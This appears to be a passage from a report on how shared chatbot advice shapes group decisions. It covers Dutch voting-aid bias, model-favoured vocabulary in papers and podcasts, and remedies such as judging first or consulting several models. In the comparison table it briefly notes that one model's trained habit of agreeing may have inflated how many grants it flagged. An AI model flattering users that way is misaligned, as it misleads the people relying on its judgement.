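The Dutch privacy watchdog, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, with two online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. These aids ask people for their views on a series of policies and show which parties agree with them. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. The parties were the far-right PVV, which came first in about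 30% of cases, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, which came first in about 25%. *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) quotes the watchdog as saying that these two parties "hoovered up" users who leaned towards any party on the right or left.

Using the voting aids as the test's standard for a good answer seems fair, but the aids also apply a single rule to everyone, and a poor choice of policy questions could skew their results too.

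More importantly, the authority measured only the chatbots' answers, so its results don't show how many people asked a chatbot, how many did what it recommended, or how they would have voted otherwise. A survey in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) gives some idea of how many people might ask. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17.2% thought they were likely to ask AI for voting advice and another 18.6% thought they might. Among those aged 55 and over, only 5.9% thought it likely.

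A rough calculation shows why the effect could be too small to see in an election result. Suppose 10% of voters ask a chatbot, and a fifth of these vote for whichever party it names. The advice then decides 2% of all votes. If 15% of these people would have voted for the PVV anyway, and the chatbots name it 30% of the time, the party gains 15% of 2%, or 0.3 percentage points. That is less than half a seat in a 150-seat parliament. If all voters asked a chatbot and followed its advice, the same bias would gain the party more than 22 seats.

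Whether chatbots would steer the electorate also depends on the outcome measured. They favored two parties on opposite sides, so the average position of the people who followed the advice might hardly change. But the parties in between would lose votes, and the parliament would be more divided.

The authority described the shortcomings as "a consequence of the way AI chatbots operate", according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. It did not accuse the developers of tilting the advice on purpose. Even without a goal, a model trained on far more text about some parties than others might default to the familiar ones, much as the model in the earlier example favored products from famous makers.

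As in the Netherlands, researchers in Denmark found that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tended to favor certain parties when people asked whom to vote for (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

### The vocabulary of biomedical papers

Chatbots' influence is much easier to measure in word use than in votes, which are secret and limited to one per voter. Researchers also have decades of text from before chatbots existed for comparison. Language models use some words more often than people do, so a sudden rise in those words can show how far the models' word choices have spread.

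Words also come in and out of fashion on their own, so measuring chatbots' effect requires estimating how common a word would have been without them. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did this with a method from studies of excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic. They analyzed 15.1 million abstracts (summaries of scientific papers) published between 2010 and 2024. For each word, they drew a line through its frequency in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect, extended the line to 2024, and compared it with the word's actual frequency that year.

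In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common in the abstracts as the trend line predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. From 2013 to 2019, no word had exceeded its expected frequency by as much as one percentage point.

Kobak and colleagues also checked whether some event might explain the change. The pandemic had a big effect on vocabulary too, but nearly all the words it added were about the papers' subject, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". Nearly all the excess words of 2024 were matters of style, mostly verbs and adjectives. A medical discovery is unlikely to have made researchers in every field use words like "showcasing".

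*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The estimate came from counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a list of words that had become unusually frequent since language models came into use. A list of 291 rare words and a separate list of ten common ones gave almost the same figure.

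This is a minimum, and a later study explains why it was so far below the likely total. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that some papers would have contained a word anyway. Let β be the share of papers that somebody wrote with a model's help, p_human the word's frequency in papers without such help and p_LLM its frequency in papers with it. The frequency that one observes is

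q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM.

Nobody can observe p_LLM directly, but it can't be more than 1. It follows that

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human).

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%, a gap of 17 percentage points. Models could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would not otherwise have contained it. So even if they put "these" in every abstract they wrote or edited, they must have worked on at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of all abstracts.

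The estimate is tighter when the word list is so long that nearly every paper edited by a model contains at least one of the words, because p_LLM is then close to 1. Holzwarth and colleagues tested this on simulated papers with a known true share, and every estimate was within two percentage points of it. They then applied the method to about 1.2 million real papers and found signs of a model's help in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025. For passages of equal length, the figure was 68% in discussions of results and 32% in descriptions of methods.

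These researchers wanted to publish in good English, and a model's suggestions helped many of them do so. No kidney researcher set out to change how the whole field writes. But words that models use unusually often used to be far rarer in papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers than in papers from countries where most people are. By 2025 this difference had almost disappeared.

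Kobak and colleagues can't distinguish papers that a model edited from papers whose authors had picked up its vocabulary and used it themselves. They expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower. That effect also complicates the estimates for 2025, since the expected frequencies come from a trend line that ends in 2022, and some people now avoid the words that chatbots are known for. In the terms used earlier, word counts in papers show that people followed the models' preferences, but not that they adopted them.

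### Words in conversation

People can paste a chatbot's words into a paper, but not into an unscripted conversation. So Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for the same words in speech. They first found them in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but speakers often read such talks from notes. Their main analysis, since extended to April 2026, therefore used podcasts. They kept 824,634 episodes, using a program that recognizes spontaneous speech by its hesitations and corrections.

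To identify the words that ChatGPT favors, researchers had several GPT models edit texts that people had written before ChatGPT came out, and counted which words became more common. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models.

For each word that ChatGPT favors, the researchers built what economists call a synthetic control, a more careful comparison than a straight line. They combined words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, in the proportions that best matched the favored word's popularity before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If the controls and the favored word had moved together for six years and then diverged, ChatGPT was a likely reason.

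In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control, an estimate of how often it would have been used without ChatGPT, between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the calculation for words that ChatGPT should not have affected, only about one in a hundred changed as much. The rise was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business ones, though the evidence for education was weaker. In sports podcasts "delve" became slightly less common, which makes sense if sports podcasters had read less of ChatGPT's prose.

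The rise extended beyond "delve." Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common in speech relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly so. Eight became less common, two of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the test as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, all at least 18 months before its actual release. They found no similar rise after any of these dates, which counts against the idea that ChatGPT merely picked up words that were already coming into fashion.

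They backed this up with an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used the same word where two would fit, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When people later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. They described the new pictures after a break of just three minutes, so the podcasts are better evidence that such habits can last.

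The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below what the synthetic control predicted, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 30% in business ones. By then, newspapers and social media had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may have wanted to avoid sounding like a machine. Later GPT models also used it less and removed it from texts they edited. The publicity and the change in the models came at about the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, have stayed more common than before.

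Speakers turned against "delve", which created a rare chance to apply the test of reversal to real people. An adviser who wanted to spread the word would have responded by pushing it harder, but nobody has reported any sign of a model doing this. The models steered people's vocabulary for a year or two without controlling it.

The stakes were also very low, because "delve" and "explore" mean much the same and a speaker loses nothing by choosing either. We should not expect a model to change people's votes or beliefs as easily as their word choice.

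### How the cases compare

The table shows, for each case, whether a shared answer reached many people, what they did, and how strong the evidence is that they would otherwise have acted differently. All these systems were commercial chatbots, so the cases can't show what a system without goals would do. The last column covers the narrower question of whether explaining what happened requires assuming that the model had a goal.

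| Case | Shared answer | Action taken | Evidence that the answer made the difference | Need for a goal in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police | No; colleagues passed on one person's search results | Police used false claims to support a ban on visiting fans | Weak: they already wanted the ban, and the invented match came after the decision | None; plausible inventions are enough |
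| Humanities grants | Yes; one model applied its own idea of DEI to many grants | Officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants | Moderate for a few odd choices, weak for the total | None, though a trained habit of agreeing may have added to the number of grants it flagged |
| Soundslice | Yes; many users heard of the same invented feature | Users uploaded tablature, and the company built the feature | Strong: the developer's own account, supported by users' screenshots | None |
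| Dutch voting advice | Mostly; two parties came first in over 56% of cases | None recorded | None: the test did not measure votes | None; familiarity with some parties could produce the same bias |
| Biomedical papers | Yes; models favored the same words for everyone | Authors published papers containing those words | Strong for use of the models, weak for adoption of their vocabulary | None, though training on approval may have shaped the style |
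| Podcasts | Yes; early GPT models shared a taste for certain words | Speakers used "delve" more, then less | Fairly strong: comparison words, earlier dates and an experiment | None, with the same doubt about training |

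## What weakens the effect

Most shared errors are harder to notice than a fashionable word like "delve", but people can still weaken a model's influence. They can do this before they read its answer, when they compare that answer with others, or when they see the results. They can also change the model itself. These measures take time or money, or reduce accuracy. Some improve decisions without reducing the model's influence.

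### Judging before reading the answer

People who form their own judgement first have something to compare the model's answer with. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded a choice before seeing an AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half the recommendations were misleading. One misleading recommendation was based on the inference that a quiet student wasn't engaged, although the student took notes and finished the work.

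When the recommendation was misleading, people who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a right answer compared with people who hadn't. When it was good, they had 0.82 times the odds, with a margin of error from 0.60 to 1.13. Judging first may therefore do no harm when the advice is good, but the experiment can't rule out a sizeable reduction in the odds of a right answer.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found in *From Tool to Teammate* that doctors did worse on some decisions when they judged a case before consulting an AI. The researchers gave 70 American doctors difficult cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% if they judged first and then consulted the AI, and 85% if they started with the AI. The difference between the last two scores could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started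 with the AI scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first. Judging first protects people from bad advice, but most of this AI's advice was good.

The doctors who judged first also pasted their answers into the chat. The AI had instructions to analyze the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers had influenced it. It is probably better to write down a judgement without showing it to the model.

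People give an AI's verdict less weight when they see it after forming their own impression. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged news stories one after another, seeing both an AI's verdict and earlier participants' judgements. The AI's verdict counted for as much as about six earlier judgements when people saw it before forming an impression, and about three and a half when they saw it afterwards.

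Designers can build this kind of pause into an interface. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that making people commit to an answer first reduces blind acceptance more reliably than explaining the AI's advice does. But three such measures failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that people often find the most effective interfaces frustrating. A gentler design shows the AI's advice only when it contradicts the user. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people followed such advice less, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

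Recording a group's judgements is useful only if somebody looks at them. A wholesaler who collected the 400 shop owners' first estimates would see that they averaged about 100, and could warn the owners that 110 was too high before anyone ordered. This protection weakens over time if people gradually adopt the model's bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, go further by not showing people the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This amounts to a majority vote of two people and the AI. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten datasets from earlier research, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a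 second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

However, when the AI was wrong, the vote was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with advice. People who had already reached the right answer kept it against wrong advice 80% of the time, whereas the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because some cases mislead both people and AI. The vote did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An organization that wants accurate decisions should consider the vote, but one that is worried about a bias in the AI may prefer people who tend to keep their own answers.

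### Finding out what happened

Feedback can lower people's trust in a misleading adviser, as it did in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but many decisions never produce a clear result. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. A voter can't compare two governments over the same four years, and no result shows whether a moral judgement was right. Feedback helps even less with self-fulfilling forecasts, because the result seems to confirm them.

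Even when results are clear, an error can take months to detect. Suppose each shop's monthly sales vary with a standard deviation of 20 units. An owner would need about 16 months of records before the model's ten-unit error was twice the standard error. If the shops' good and bad months are unrelated, 400 owners who pooled their records would see the error after one month, but they would have to do some bookkeeping and be willing to show competitors their sales.

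### Asking more than one model

A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

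Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But shared errors can have serious consequences whatever their cause. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, but a good applicant whom one model underrated would have had trouble finding a firm whose model didn't underrate them too.

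Agreement among advisers should raise our confidence only if they are less likely to agree on a wrong answer than on a right one. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the formula for K independent advisers who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p. If they all agree, the probability that they are right is

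1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K).

For three advisers who are each right 80% of the time, this is 98.5%.

Now suppose the three advisers share most of their errors. A flaw in their common training data makes all three wrong on 150 of 1,000 questions. On the other 850, each is wrong about 50 times, independently of the others. Each adviser is still right 80% of the time, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. The table shows how often the advisers' answer is right.

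| Advice | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 84% |
| All three agree | 98.5% | 82.5% |
| Two against one | 80% | 94% |

When advisers share errors, three who agree are barely more reliable than one. A split vote is more reliable than a unanimous one, because any disagreement shows that the shared flaw isn't affecting this question. But real advisers split more often on hard questions, which makes their split votes less reliable than in this example.

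Sasahara and colleagues point out that even good advisers often disagree. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will be on each side in 61% of cases, although the majority is almost always right. If a panel disagrees much less than this, and the questions aren't unusually easy, its members probably share errors. Asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't fix shared errors. If the model is usually wrong on that question, more answers make a wrong majority more likely.

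Showing people that models disagree can help, within limits. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI systems that were each right 70% of the time. Three advisers improved accuracy more than one did, but five brought no further gain. People relied too much on a panel that agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

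Different models seem to have some independent information. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found that groups of three small models from different companies became more accurate by discussing a problem, but groups of three copies of one model did not. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined 15 models' forecasts by learning how much weight to give each one. The combination did better than any single model, though the models were still much less accurate than a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome.

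One could also build a second adviser to cancel out the first one's error. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment, participants' average error was 24.9 with a correcting adviser and 30.3 without it, though the estimate is imprecise. However, the researchers needed the right answer to calculate the correction, and anyone who has the right answer could give it to people directly.

### Changing the model's answers

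Developers could have a model state a confidence level, or give a range, as Heitzig's oracle does. If a stated margin of error led shop owners to cut the weight they gave the model from 0.4 to 0.2, the surplus would halve. But the owners would also discount good answers. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists whose AI displayed its uncertainty were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription that it suggested accepting. Those whose AI gave only a verdict sometimes relied on it too much.

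Confident statements risk strengthening the effect. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which information about the AI's certainty improved doctors' diagnoses overall, but made them worse when the AI appeared highly certain. An AI may well express a bias from its training data with high certainty, because nothing in the data contradicts it.

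A model could also give different people different answers. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to a cold winter and a 40% chance to a wet one, and 400 shop owners ask whether to stock coats or umbrellas. If it recommends coats to everyone, all 400 will have the wrong stock in a wet winter. If it recommends coats to 240 of them and umbrellas to 160, at least 160 will have the right stock in either case. This protects the town from having every shop wrong at once, but if the model assigns the recommendations at random, each owner's chance of good advice falls from 60% to 52%. An owner who knew about the policy would therefore have reason to use another model.

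Random variation around a biased answer lacks even this benefit. If the shop model gave the owners answers scattered evenly between 90 and 130, the average would still be ten too high. The errors themselves have to differ, as they did when Lu and colleagues simulated a crowd in which each user saw a prediction from a separate AI with independent errors. With AIs that were right 85% of the time, the crowd's final verdict was right 99% of the time. When everyone saw the same prediction, the verdict was right 85% of the time, though no individual got worse advice. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that developers can't easily supply a crowd with good models whose errors are independent.

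For creative work, a model can ask questions instead of making suggestions. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied when they refined them with a model that asked questions, and less varied when the model offered suggestions or took the lead. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports that stories were more varied, and no less creative, when a person planned them and AI did the rest. Having a person revise the finished story also increased variety, but made the stories somewhat less creative.

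Personalized answers are another source of variety, but they have a different drawback. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), AI agents that knew a user's tastes kept people's choices distinct from one another's but narrowed the range of things each person chose.

### Advice against common biases

In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organization that applies psychology to policy, tested whether AI advice could reduce well-known errors of judgement. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the trial of 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Some had no AI and some could choose to consult Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Others had to send it at least one message before answering. For the last group, BIT told the model to ask questions that would make people reflect, and not to give answers.

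In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard of a better room that was free. Without AI, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when they had paid the full price than when they had paid a small deposit, though sensible people would switch in both cases. The table shows the size of this bias and three others.

| What should not have affected the choice | No AI | Required to consult the AI | AI that asked questions |
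|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent on a room | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Bad luck on a route that is usually better | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| A random number, before estimating daily births in the US | 24,000 births | 2,000 births | 20,000 births |
| An extra, clearly inferior magazine subscription | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

The AI that gave answers greatly reduced the first three biases but made the last one worse. It tended to steer people to the cheap option when the inferior subscription was absent. When that subscription was included, the AI correctly identified it as a decoy, then recommended the expensive option that the decoy was meant to promote. The AI that asked questions had no clear effect on any of the four biases, though it made people's answers to two versions of the trolley problem more consistent.

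These benefits did not carry over to later scenarios without the AI, where the groups showed no significant difference in bias. Many people also dropped out. Of those without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult it and 65% of those whose AI asked questions. BIT calculated that if the people who left were very different from those who stayed, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

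### When a shared adviser leaves a group better off

In the trial by He and colleagues, medical trainees had fewer errors in common when they all used the same AI. This suggests a good reason not to worry too much about shared advice. People already make many of the same mistakes, and pooling their judgements won't remove them. An adviser who moves everyone in one direction may be moving them away from a shared prejudice.

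For averages, we can work out when this holds. Suppose a large group's own average is wrong by c, the model is wrong by b, and people give it a weight of w. Their new average is wrong by

(1 − w)c + wb.

If all 400 shop owners tend to underestimate sales by 15 units and give the model's answer a weight of 0.4, a model that is 10 units too high reduces the error of their average from 15 units to 5. At that weight, any model whose error is between 15 units too low and 60 too high would help. So a model doesn't have to be very accurate to improve on a strong prejudice. But it can't help a large group that has no shared error, and it makes things worse if it has picked up the group's own prejudice in a stronger form.

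Lu and colleagues analyze groups whose members answer a yes-or-no question in turn and can see earlier members' answers. Suppose each person alone is right 70% of the time. If everyone follows a shared AI, the group is right as often as the AI is. If people treat the AI as weak evidence, the group is right 89% of the time when the AI is right and 62% of the time when it is wrong. Following the AI is better on average if it is right more than about 84.5% of the time. If letting one of its errors stand is five times as bad as overturning one of its correct answers, following it is better only if it is right more than 96% of the time.

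These thresholds apply to people who influence one another. If the same people voted separately and their errors were independent, a large majority would almost always be right, and following the AI could only do harm. But people may know very little. In the news experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalyzed, people judging alone were right about 51.5% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time, so most of them would have done better to trust it more.

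It also matters whether the group can survive everyone being wrong at once. If 400 doctors who are each right 70% of the time follow an AI that is right 85% of the time, they make half as many mistakes, which is a clear gain when they are treating different patients with different illnesses. If 400 banks follow the same AI on whether house prices will fall, they will also be wrong half as often, but they will all be wrong at the same time, leaving no sound bank to lend to the others.
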